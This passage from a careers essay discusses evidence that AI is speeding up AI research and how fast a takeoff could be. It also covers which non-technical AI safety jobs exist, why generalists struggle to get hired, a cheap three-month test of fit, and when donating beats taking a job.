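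thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main conclusions. METR thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident about them.

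The estimate depends a lot on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different analyses of the tests give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports two more of METR's caveats. The acceleration may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

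Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can produce a single jump, whereas a feedback loop should keep accelerating progress. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

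OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of the company's research tasks that its AI agents could complete alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing some of the code that runs finished models. So AI already helps substantially, but people still do a lot of the work. Naam's doubts about the famous graphs rest largely on this sort of data. He uses little or none from Anthropic, which he says hasn't released figures of the same quality, so his case doesn't directly contradict METR's.

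In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't work on the report, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers. She starts from the doubling in overall progress. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so better methods must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding a method takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no additional compute for experiments, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

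Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. But if her estimate is roughly right, AI has made each researcher ten times as fast and the company only twice as fast, so bottlenecks already prevent most of the benefit.

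It is still unclear whether the acceleration can sustain itself. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at around 9 percent per point, well short of that threshold. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity, compared with four times at 15 percent. They called the calculation rough, however, and saw signs that the gain per point was rising.

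METR's report came out seven weeks later and strengthens the case for a fast takeoff without proving it. Davidson thinks it refutes the strongest bottleneck theories, which implied that more research labour would achieve little without more chips. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow progress later, and says the question "could go either way". Even if the loop never sustains itself, he expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI does all the AI research. A person choosing work should therefore take a takeoff of a few months seriously, but shouldn't plan only for that.

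### Eight months, five years or twenty

The estimates below start from the point when AI can do most AI research. They are rough judgements based on how long it takes to find a job, spend a donation, hold an election and pass a law.

| | Eight months | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour matters until | The first few months, for people already in a role | Year two or three for most desk work | Year ten or later, if employers adopt AI slowly |
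| Money matters until | About the start | Year three or four | Near the end |
| A vote matters until | The last election before takeoff | The first or second election | The third or fourth election, perhaps later |
| Public voice matters until | The first few weeks | Year three or four | Year fifteen or so |
| Needed beforehand | Trained staff, funded groups, draft laws, informed politicians | A basic grasp of the subject, some savings, groups that can grow | A habit of civic involvement, skills that can change |

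In an eight-month takeoff, almost everything depends on what people did earlier. A newcomer could spend three of those months finding a role. A donation helps only if it reaches a group that can use it immediately, since hiring staff also takes months. The United States elects its House of Representatives every two years, so there is about a one in three chance that an election falls within the eight months, and the winners would take office later. The political response therefore depends on who already holds office and whether they understand the problem.

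Public protest can work faster, because a frightened politician can act within days, but people have to know that something is happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after mid-July. A similar delay would use up almost half of an eight-month takeoff.

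Five years is long enough for people to notice what is happening and respond. Someone who had never thought about AI could see a neighbour lose a job in the first year, join a campaign in the second and help to change a law in the third. Money can pay for new staff as well as existing ones. The copywriter's ordinary writing may lose most of its value early on, because the takeoff begins with AI that is already good at desk work, but their knowledge of a local community or standing in it could stay useful for longer.

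If takeoff lasts twenty years, governments have time to make mistakes and correct them. MacAskill and Taylor argue, in their note for Forethought, that a slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and more help from AI systems that people still control. Donors might also be able to pay for such systems to do safety research for years, which is one reason money could stay useful after most human researchers have stopped contributing. But a slow takeoff prolongs the value of a vote more reliably than the value of a skill. AI could be able to do an accountant's work in year one, and the accountant might keep the job only because the firm is slow to change. A vote still counts in year ten if elections are still free and governments still control the AI systems.

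MacAskill and Taylor expect later takeoffs to be slower, partly because AI will probably automate software research before chip design and chip production, where progress takes longer. If they're right, an early, fast takeoff or a late, slow one is more likely than the early, slow and late, fast takeoffs described at the beginning. Someone who expects a takeoff in 2028 should put more weight on the eight-month column than someone who expects one in 2045.

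### Which work will AI take over first?

Some people in AI safety think AI will take over safety research (technical work on making AI systems behave as intended) before it takes over organisational and relational work, such as recruiting volunteers or winning an official's trust. If they are right, non-technical people would stay useful after researchers became redundant.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. A computer can check in hours whether a new method trains a small model faster, but you may need a year to find out whether a councillor trusts you. Some officials will also insist on dealing with a person. If research becomes cheap and plentiful, the tasks that still need people will limit progress, so each hour spent on them will be worth more.

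However, a lot of safety research is hard to check too. It is much harder to tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest than to tell whether it trains faster. thezvi reported in November that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, underperforms on safety research tasks. OpenAI also recorded 77 percent more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, through new hires and researchers who moved over from other work. The increase may reflect greater worry about the risks rather than weakness in its AI agents, but the field doesn't look like it is about to run without people. AI might well automate the research that makes models more powerful some time before it automates safety research.

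Organisational work isn't especially safe either. Much of it is scheduling, bookkeeping, drafting emails and writing reports for funders, all of which AI can do. The part that requires trust tends to go to people with contacts and a reputation, and the care worker and the copywriter have neither in AI safety. Some of the work, such as finding offices and booking retreats, exists only because the researchers are human, and would disappear if AI replaced them.

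The shorter the takeoff, the smaller the advantage of relational work. Suppose AI takes over safety research halfway through the takeoff and relational work three-quarters of the way through. People who do relational work would stay useful for five years longer in a twenty-year takeoff, but only two months longer in an eight-month one. A job that lasts longer also doesn't necessarily affect what happens with AI. Care home residents will need care workers throughout the takeoff, and that care matters a great deal to them, but it doesn't make powerful AI systems safer.

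So the claim is a modest reason for someone who already does relational work well to continue, but a poor reason for a newcomer to choose an office job in AI safety and expect that job to outlast the research.

### What helps at every speed, and what is a bet

A few small steps are useful in all three columns of the table. People can learn enough about AI to explain the risk to a neighbour or a politician, join an existing group, and write to a representative now. In an eight-month takeoff, the representative will at least have heard the argument before the crisis, and in a longer one the writer has time to follow up. Taking short courses in skills with many uses, saving some money, and donating to groups that can spend the money soon are also fairly safe choices.

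A long degree is useful mainly if AI takes many years to match competent people at most desk work, and a slow takeoff after that point helps less often than one might expect. If a student begins a four-year course now and AI reaches that level in 2029, they graduate a year or so later into a job market where AI can already do much of what they learned. The remaining fifteen years of takeoff help only if employers are slow to adopt AI, or if the degree leads to work that people want a human to do.

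A junior political career is more promising than it looks, because it clearly fails only if takeoff is both early and fast. Suppose the student wins a seat on a local council in 2031 and needs ten years to reach the national parliament. If takeoff is early and slow, they arrive in 2041, with three years of it left. If it is late and fast, they have been in parliament for more than two years when it begins. Most councillors never get that far, so the student would have to like local politics for its own sake.

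Preparing for emergencies is more useful if takeoff is fast, whether it comes early or late. MacAskill and Taylor think detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. People without technical skills can prepare the political side of such plans. A campaign group could agree in advance who will call which politician, what they will ask for and what event should prompt the calls, and the copywriter could draft the letters now.

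These preparations go out of date as politicians lose their seats and campaigners move away. If keeping them current takes ten hours a year, that adds up to about 30 hours by 2029 and 180 by 2044, which is little enough to be worthwhile even if the chance of a fast takeoff is small. Leaving a job to stand by for an emergency would be a much bigger sacrifice and add little, since most of the work is a few phone calls that somebody with a job can also make.

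## Which jobs on AI risk need neither coding nor management, and who gets them?

People can write letters and make phone calls while holding an ordinary job. Someone who wants to work on AI risk full-time needs an employer, and employers differ a lot in what they expect of new recruits on the first day.

### What the jobs require

| Work | Typical tasks | Needed on the first day | Management experience? |
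|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | Explaining research to outsiders, editing reports, writing newsletters | Good samples and a sound grasp of AI risk | No |
| Video and social media | Writing scripts, filming, editing clips, running accounts | A portfolio or an audience | No |
| Events and office support | Booking rooms, registering guests, arranging travel and visas | Reliability and attention to detail | Not for an assistant, but yes for whoever runs the event |
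| Bookkeeping and personnel | Paying invoices and salaries, keeping staff records | Training or experience in the trade | Not for a bookkeeper, but usually for a head of finance or HR |
| Recruiting support | Arranging interviews, answering applicants, sending out test tasks | Tact, accuracy and some knowledge of the field | Not for an assistant |
| Junior policy work | Following bills, drafting briefings, answering letters | Often a degree, sometimes citizenship and a home near the capital | No |
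| Campaign work | Calling supporters, writing to politicians, staffing stalls | Ease with strangers, usually some volunteering | Little at first, more once there are volunteers to direct |
| Programme manager, chief of staff, head of operations | Running projects, staff and budgets | A record of having done it | Yes |

The same job title can cover very different work. In a team of six, an "operations associate" may be the only person doing operations, and may have to order laptops and choose a payroll provider with nobody to ask for advice. In a team of sixty, an operations associate may book rooms for an experienced manager. Applicants can find out what the job involves by asking who would supervise them and how the last person in the role spent most of the week.

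Writing is probably the most open of these to people without technical training. 80,000 Hours sees a shortage of clear explanations for the public, journalists and policymakers, because insiders have written most AI safety material for other insiders. Dickens came to a similar view in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, after reviewing 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He argues that research reduces risk only if governments and companies act on it, and he thinks persuading them is neglected. But paid jobs in neglected work can be hard to find, because few organisations do it.

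*AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) describes Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a humanities graduate who became worried about AI in 2023 and began posting about it online. She later spent a year in a paid job as digital communications officer at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. She has since left to work independently because she wanted to speak more freely than a government job allowed.

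Employers have some reason to be choosy about writers. A commenter on Severin's post warned that fanaticism, jargon and contempt for other views turn people against the cause. Writers also need to know the objections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to all of humanity. Someone who learned about AI risk last month will struggle to answer a reader who raises this.

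Video is harder for a beginner to enter. The Philadelphia Inquirer found AI safety groups signing up video creators to spread their message, but the groups mostly approached people who already made science videos or posted about AI, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium. Those creators bring an audience. A beginner without one is more likely to find work cutting clips or checking scripts for an established creator.

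The support jobs are more varied than most lists suggest. In 2022, Severin listed shortages that other organisers had mentioned to him, including bookkeepers, visa advisers and people to work out salaries and health insurance. He also pointed to graphic designers, cooks and cleaners who had found useful work in the field. The list is four years old, though, and an organiser who says the field needs bookkeepers may have no money to employ one.

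80,000 Hours thinks policy work has especially good openings for people with government experience, even if that experience has nothing to do with AI. None of the three people has any. The student could get some within a year or two by working for a member of parliament or a local council, which would also qualify them for political work in general if AI progress turned out to be slow.

Campaign work has a large potential payoff and growing competition. *Best practices already exist* argues that getting known safety practices adopted matters more than finding new ones. It cites a tentative estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a strong, enforced international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 percent to about 7 percent. The higher figure assumes roughly today's effort, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. An entire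 movement might achieve that reduction with the help of several governments, so one campaign assistant could take credit for only a tiny share of it. That share could be zero if an equally good applicant would have taken the job, and the essay reports that more and more people with technical backgrounds are moving into advocacy and often doing very well.

### Which of these jobs are most urgent?

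Claire Zabel, whose calculation about the cost of a month's delay came up earlier, has also suggested priorities. Rodriguez reports that Zabel thinks most people should be doing one of three things:

- influencing AI companies, as employees or as outside advocates
- influencing policy that can move very fast
- doing safety research that can pay off quickly

Pressuring AI companies from outside is the work best suited to a writer. Groups such as Nightingale and the Midas Project tell the public what the companies are actually doing. In the headline of a November essay, 80,000 Hours (2026) called being a nuisance to AI companies "a real job now".

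A non-technical employee inside a company has less influence. Zabel thinks that how people at the leading companies use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there. This is most plausible for staff the company would struggle to replace. Shapira mentions an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,300 employees of such companies. An office assistant who took a job there to sign the next letter would add only one name, and their everyday work would help the company run.

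Rodriguez names several employers for fast policy work: Encode and the Secure AI Project, which push for strong state laws in the United States, and government offices that work directly on AI. This category includes junior policy and campaign jobs. They suit a short timeline because a state bill can pass or fail within months.

Rodriguez's examples of quick safety research are tests of how dangerous AI models might be. METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute all run such tests. People who can't do the research can still work for those who do. Suppose an assistant saves each of four researchers five hours a week by handling their travel bookings, forms and scheduling. That frees 20 hours a week for research, or half of a full-time researcher's time. The gain is smaller if another applicant would have done the job nearly as well, or if AI could soon do most of the scheduling.

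Because Zabel's job is to plan for short timelines, her priorities suit someone who expects an early takeoff better than someone preparing for 2045. Her employer, Coefficient Giving, is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours, which published Rodriguez's appeal, and it funds some of the groups named above. Rodriguez discloses this funding. The advice may still be right, but Zabel's and Rodriguez's views on which groups deserve applicants are not independent.

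Much of the newest money and hiring is aimed at people with other skills. In September, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* listed new opportunities in the field: Coefficient Giving was offering founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, a new institute wanted to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January, and two groups were organising the staff of AI companies. For everyone else, the author said he was still working on a good answer. He offered what he called a boring list, mostly of things people can do without being hired.

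### A shortage with hundreds of applicants

Employers in AI safety and generalists looking for work both complain that they can't find each other, and both complaints seem to be true.

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people into the field, described hiring from the employers' side, based on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior people. By their count, around 20 research fellowships (training placements that usually last a few months) would take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven fellowships for all other kinds of work would take about 300. An aspiring researcher can move from an introductory course to a supervised project, then to a well-known fellowship and a junior job, whereas a generalist typically runs a student group and then hopes for a job offer.

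A research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people. Other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications, but only 0 to 5 of the applicants meet the core requirements: strong commitment to the mission, good knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops" from "soft ops". Hard ops is work with its own professional training, such as finance, law and HR, and an organisation can usually hire an experienced professional who knows nothing about AI safety to do it. Soft ops is generalist work, such as managing programmes and looking after trainees. Kairos and Constellation think people in these jobs need to know the field in detail to notice which opportunities are worth pursuing.

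That is fairly good news for anyone willing to learn bookkeeping, because employers won't mind if they know nothing about AI. But an organisation that can hire any bookkeeper in the city will rarely lack one, and the second-best applicant will probably do the job about as well as the best. The counterfactual impact of taking the job is therefore small, as it was for Maria at the food bank. Soft ops jobs offer more impact to the few people who can get them.

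The two organisations had an interest in describing a shortage, since they were advertising a remedy for it. Their Generator Residency trained 15 to 30 generalists for three months, with mentors, office space and a budget for their own projects. They hoped most residents who wanted a full-time job at a high-impact organisation would have one within a year of the programme's end, which would mean at most 30 jobs. The programme ended on 28 August 2026, so nobody can say before August 2027 whether they met that target.

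Their own figures also suggest that vacancies may be scarce. They estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety. If 400 people did this work, a fifth of them left each year, and employers created a quarter more jobs, there would be 180 vacancies a year (80 + 100), many of them for experienced managers. If those guesses are anywhere near right, the 300 people completing non-research fellowships would outnumber the vacancies even if no one else applied.

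Two people trying to enter the field looked more closely at how its employers hire. They approached about 20 organisations in 2026 and heard back from 12. Their findings come from seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written answer. Most of these came from organisations that work on governance or field-building. The sample is tiny, and they acknowledge that their own experience made them likely to see a problem.

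Nearly all the people consulted said or implied that they found most of their staff through personal connections. Advertised vacancies often brought in too few applicants, or applicants who didn't know the field. AI has made this worse. Anybody can now produce a fluent application in minutes, so employers can no longer use applications to judge how clearly someone thinks or how much they want the job.

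The interviewees disagreed about what to look for in applicants. Some put commitment to the mission first, because an employee can learn the rest. Others put professional skill first and assumed that anyone who applied at the salaries on offer must care about the cause. The same person could therefore be an obvious choice at one organisation and get no reply from another. Employers came closest to agreeing on *work tests*, in which applicants do a sample of the job. These should help someone who is good at the work but has an unimpressive CV, if they get as far as the test.

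These employers most lacked senior people. They seemed to have enough keen beginners, but too few people with years of experience in operations, management, policy or communications outside AI safety. Several thought that a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years or decades to develop. They disagreed about people who manage researchers, and one interviewee considered prior knowledge essential for that role. The leader of one small research organisation had no such shortage, having recently filled an operations job through a referral.

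A shortage and mass rejection can easily exist together. Suppose 300 people apply for a job. One in five is strongly committed to reducing AI risk, one in ten knows the field well, and one in ten would be good at the work. If these qualities were unrelated, the expected number of applicants with all three would be

300 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6.

The employer would probably find nobody suitable and would reject at least 299 people. In practice, people who know the field tend to be committed to it, so the number of suitable applicants would be somewhat higher. That fits the 0 to 5 that Kairos and Constellation report.

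Employers therefore create part of the shortage by requiring applicants to know the field. If the organisation in the example taught new staff instead, it would have six suitable applicants. If it's true that a capable outsider can learn enough in weeks, more employers should probably try this. But a team of six may have nobody free to teach, and a beginner who chooses the wrong trainees for a fellowship may not find out for a year.

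Application numbers also make the odds look worse than they are. If 800 people each apply for ten of the same 20 jobs, each job gets 400 applications on average. Each application then has a 1 in 400 chance of success, but each person has a 1 in 40 chance of getting one of the jobs. Those odds are still poor, and they are worse for people unknown to all 20 employers.

For a newcomer, "AI safety needs generalists" means in practice only that organisations need more suitable applicants. An organisation that has found nobody suitable gains a great deal from one such applicant, while an unsuitable one just adds ten minutes of reading. So it makes sense to spend time becoming suitable for one kind of job before applying for many.

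### People who tried

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes doing nearly everything that advisers recommend. She is a freelance web designer and developer, so she has more technical skill than the student, the care worker or the copywriter. After a video about *AI 2027* alarmed her in late 2025, she took an introductory course on effective altruism and spoke to two career advice services. As a volunteer, she interviewed users and redesigned the events page for AISafety.com, then rebranded and rebuilt the website of IAIGA.org and set up a database of signatures. She also attended a large conference in London, completed a short course on AI safety and redesigned her portfolio.

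After about six months of treating her paid work like a side project, she had some promising leads but no paid contract, even though everyone had told her the field needed her skills. She was still hopeful, but she thought few people would get as far as she had, and she had heard rumours of organisations exploiting people who felt they had to work for free.

If those websites now work better, her time wasn't wasted. Two organisations got professional design work they might otherwise have gone without, which contributes to AI safety even if nobody ever employs her. But helping this way requires being able to do months of skilled work without pay. The care worker can't, and the copywriter could only by living on savings that may soon have to replace a wage.

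The replies to her post suggest her experience is common, although people with bad experiences are more likely to reply. One woman had been looking for a high-impact operations job for more than six months and had been unemployed for fifteen months. Another had worked in communications for over 20 years, partly for AI safety organisations, and still hadn't come across the shortage she kept hearing about. A third asked whether the field favoured people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most, and said one of her mentors was leaving to earn an income.

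A commenter who works in public affairs reasonably objected that nobody would need to do months of unpaid work to get a job if there were huge demand for generalists. The commenter said the field sounded more like publishing, which is famously competitive, and that people should at least say it lacks *highly skilled* generalists.

Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared Marais's doubts about the common advice to write in public. He thought people should instead show success at the work they want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. He also found it hard to advertise for skilled people. Inviting anyone who can do X to apply mostly tests their confidence, and inviting only those who have done X excludes people who could learn. Asking trusted contacts for names works well, but then he never hires anyone from outside his own circle.

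Rodriguez gives a more encouraging example in Anca Florescu, who switched to AI safety after about 15 years of running operations at a fast-growing education company. Her old job had nothing to do with AI, so her case shows that an outsider can enter the field. But she was also the kind of experienced manager the interviewed employers said they couldn't find, which makes her a poor guide for someone who has never managed anything. Rodriguez uses her story to recommend an AI career adviser that 80,000 Hours built, and an organization advertising its own service naturally picks a client who succeeded.

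Career advice has this problem more generally, because people who found jobs in the field write most of it. 80,000 Hours' article on non-technical work is by a writer who went to graduate school in medieval history and found that her skills carried over well. Another commenter on Marais's post pointed out that everyone an insider works with applied successfully, so insiders can sincerely believe that getting a job is only a matter of time. Rodriguez, who is more candid than most, says that some of her lowest moments in her twenties came while she was applying for jobs in effective altruism. Her colleagues say that people fairly often drop out once they see how much work a switch takes.

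Of the three people, the copywriter has the best chance of a job soon, because some employers say they are short of professional experience like the copywriter's decades of paid writing. Age may count against the copywriter, though. One commenter had attended an online session on generalists where many questioners were convinced that employers discriminated against them for being older, but she didn't claim to know whether they were right. Short contracts may suit the copywriter better than a permanent post. Another commenter suggested that organisations hire outsiders for a few months, for example to write a communications plan, so both sides can find out whether they get on.

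The care worker has less evidence to rely on. 80,000 Hours mentions a man who moved from tech support into an AI-related job, where one of his colleagues was a former critical care nurse. The article's explanation is that good nurses are organised problem-solvers. Good care workers are too, but nurses have a professional qualification that recruiters recognise, and one example shows only that such a switch is possible.

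The same article's advice not to feel bound by past choices is sound for the student. At 20, they could still learn bookkeeping, campaigning or policy work. They are also the most likely of the three to get a fellowship place, since they can move to another city for three months. Marais hoped for programmes that didn't require moving.

### A cheap test of fit

People can't tell from a list of jobs whether they would get one. They can find out with a moderate amount of time and money, as long as they set a limit in advance.

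A sensible start is to spend an evening writing down what your current work involves. Kasewa, in *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes*, says he has advised about 1,400 people for 80,000 Hours and is often surprised by how much progress they make by answering simple questions about their situation. He asks what their job is like, which tasks it involves and whether it includes management. The care worker might notice that they already train new colleagues and calm angry relatives, neither of which appears in their job title.

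The rest of the test takes about three months. The hours below are rough guesses.

| Step | Hours | A good sign |
|---|---|---|
| An introductory course on AI risk | 25 | You finish it and want to know more |
| One piece of public work | 20 | A stranger uses it or passes it on |
| Five conversations | 5 | Somebody offers an introduction or names a suitable vacancy |
| Twelve applications | 36 | An employer offers an interview or sets a work test |

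That comes to 86 hours, or between six and seven a week. The care worker may need six months instead of three.

The course matters because many employers reject people who don't know the field. BlueDot, a charity that teaches AI safety, offers a short introduction and a longer course on strategy. Further courses add less. One commenter who wanted an operations job had taken four courses and was still looking.

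The public work should resemble the job, as West advised. The copywriter could turn a technical report into a page that a neighbour would read to the end, and send it to the organisation that wrote the report. The student could write a two-page briefing on a bill before the local legislature. Someone interested in events could help at one and ask the organiser for a written reference. Agreeing on the task and an end date beforehand can help keep voluntary work for an organisation from becoming an unpaid job.

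Because so many jobs go to people whom somebody recommends, it makes sense to talk to people before sending most applications. It helps to talk to at least one person who does the job, one who has hired for it and one who tried to get it and gave up. The most useful question for an employer is how they found their last hire. If every employer says a friend recommended the person, another twenty cold applications are unlikely to help.

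Twelve applications is an arbitrary number, but it is large enough to be informative. Imagine two kinds of applicant. A promising one has a 20 percent chance of an interview or work test each time, and an unpromising one has a 3 percent chance. The probability of hearing nothing useful from all twelve employers is

0.8¹² ≈ 0.07 for the promising applicant, and

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69 for the unpromising one.

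Twelve failures are therefore about ten times as likely for an unpromising applicant as for a promising one. Someone who started out thinking they were equally likely to be either should now be about 90 percent sure they are unpromising, at least for these jobs and with their present contacts. The calculation treats the twelve results as independent, but they aren't quite, because a badly written CV would hurt every application, so it is worth having someone in the field read the CV after the first four failures.

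The 20 percent figure is at most somewhat optimistic for a strong candidate. One person moving into work on existential risk recorded 27 applications, seven work tests and eight interviews with five organisations in the first four months of 2025. They had received 50 rejections during their search. The work tests took 27 hours and paid $1,510, or about $56 an hour.

Under one possible stopping rule, an applicant stops if none of the twelve applications leads to an interview or a test. If one does, they ask that employer what was missing, fix it if they can, and send six more applications. If two or more do, they continue for another three months. The rule should also include a financial limit, such as never letting savings fall below six months' expenses. It is best to write the rule down before the first application and give a copy to a friend, because people find it hard to stop when they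 have just had a kind rejection.

Whether the 86 hours are worth it depends on the chance of success. At 5 percent, the search takes 1,720 hours for every job found (86 ÷ 0.05), or roughly a year of full-time work. That is reasonable if the job would last several years and do much more good than whatever the person would otherwise have done. At 1 percent, it takes five working years, and an early takeoff would probably arrive before the search proved worthwhile. The course and the conversations are also useful to a voter or volunteer, so the time spent only on the search is somewhat less than these figures.

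Rodriguez would find three months too slow. On 30 November she asked listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and aim to apply for several jobs before Christmas. That timeline is reasonable for people like Florescu, who could already do the work. A beginner who followed it would be applying before finishing an introductory course, and employers would mostly turn them down for not knowing the field. But sending two of the twelve applications early does little harm, and the applicant would learn more about the job from a work test in December than from another month of reading.

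Someone who reaches the end of the test without an interview has learned that these employers, on the evidence they had, preferred other candidates. It would make sense to apply again only after a real change, such as a bookkeeping certificate, a year in a councillor's office or a contact who will recommend them.

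## When does earning money to donate do more than a job on AI risk?

Someone who applies for jobs on AI risk and hears nothing can still pay for another person to do the work. Anyone with spare income can start donating this week, and some people earn to give, which means choosing a job for its pay in order to donate more. A job on AI risk may still do more good, depending on how likely the person is to get one, how much better they would be than the next candidate, and how much good another dollar does in a field that may soon be very well funded.

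### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A person earns $50,000 a year and gives away 10 percent of it, or $5,000. If an AI safety group spends $120,000 a year on each employee, the gift pays for

5,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 4.2 percent of a staff-year.

Suppose the same person has a 10 percent chance of getting a job at the group, and would do 20 percent more good in it than the next candidate. Trying for the job is then worth

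0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent of a staff-year

for each year the job would last. Donating is about twice as good. The job wins if the person's advantage over the next candidate is more than about 42 percent, or if a donated dollar does less than about half as much good as the example assumes.

This comparison assumes that trying for the job means giving up the donation. That is true of someone who cuts their paid hours to volunteer or retrain, as Marais did when she treated her paid work like a side project for six months. It isn't true of someone who applies in the evenings, because they keep their wage and can donate if nobody hires them. Their expected contribution is

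0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 4.2 ≈ 5.8 percent of a staff-year,

which is more than the 4.2 percent from donating without applying. Once an employer makes an offer, the choice is between 20 percent and 4.2 percent, and the job wins easily. So people on ordinary wages should usually donate while they test the job market cheaply. They only have to choose between the two when an attempt to get hired would use up the money they would have given.

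The example also favors the donation over the job. It subtracts what the next candidate would have done in the job, but assumes that the employee funded by the donation would otherwise have done nothing useful. If that employee would have done half as much good elsewhere, the donation is worth 2.1 percent of a staff-year, about the same as the attempt to get the job.

How much a donor can contribute depends heavily on pay. If the care worker earned $25,000 and gave 10 percent, the gift would fund 2.1 percent of a staff-year and would be harder to spare. A military officer with a friend in finance thought he might get a job in that field paying £250,000 a year. Someone who replied to him calculated that he could live on £45,000 and, with British tax relief, donate about £185,000. That would fund roughly two staff-years at the example's price, many times more than he could expect to add by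 taking an operations job. People came up with earning to give for cases like this, but few people could get such a job.

### A student's calculator

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Hazem concluded that a new AI safety researcher does as much good as a donor who gives $5.1 million a year to the charities that GiveWell recommends, which save lives cheaply in poor countries. He was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between AI safety research and founding a company in order to donate the profits, and he made the comparison in a spreadsheet that he built with a lot of help from an AI model.

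Hazem's calculation starts with a 0.75 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts that risk by a twentieth. A graduate with 3.6 working years before AGI arrives, who is less productive than senior colleagues, adds the equivalent of 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000. Hazem counts only 30 percent of that, because someone else might have done the rest. He then multiplies the reduction in risk by about 90 billion lives. To convert the lives saved into dollars, he uses GiveWell's figure of around $4,000 per life, adjusting for the chance that AI makes the charity's work redundant or cuts short the lives the charity saves.

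The result depends heavily on some of these assumptions. About 8 billion of the 90 billion people are alive today, and the rest are future people who would never be born. If you count only the living, the $5.1 million falls to about $450,000. Nobody has measured how much research reduces the risk, so the twentieth is a guess. In May, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group had estimated the risk at 25 percent, not the 0.75 percent Hazem had attributed to it. Using 25 percent would multiply the result by about 33. Hazem admitted that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what follows from sceptical assumptions.

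Another problem with the GiveWell comparison is that it doesn't show whether a job in AI safety research does more than a donation to that research. Both support the same kind of work, so the probability of catastrophe and the 90 billion lives cancel out, leaving only how much the new researcher adds. Hazem assumes that a beginner produces 30 percent as much as an average researcher and that 30 percent of that work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the beginner adds 9 percent of a researcher-year. At $120,000 a year, a donor could fund that much research for $10,800. In the third and fourth years, when the researcher is more productive, it would take $25,200. The care worker couldn't afford either sum, but both are far below $5.1 million.

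Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, commented on Hazem's post that the hard part is making sure one's effect is positive. Dickens added that much past safety research probably did harm by making AI easier to sell. This objection applies to donations as much as to jobs. However, a donor who concludes that a group is doing harm can stop giving immediately, while an employee has to find other work.

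### How much money does the field have?

Another dollar is likely to do less good when the field already has more money. Todd estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures gives through Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including malaria, housing and farm animals (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that giving on AI might not rise dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later. But by May, its AI teams expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI in 2026.

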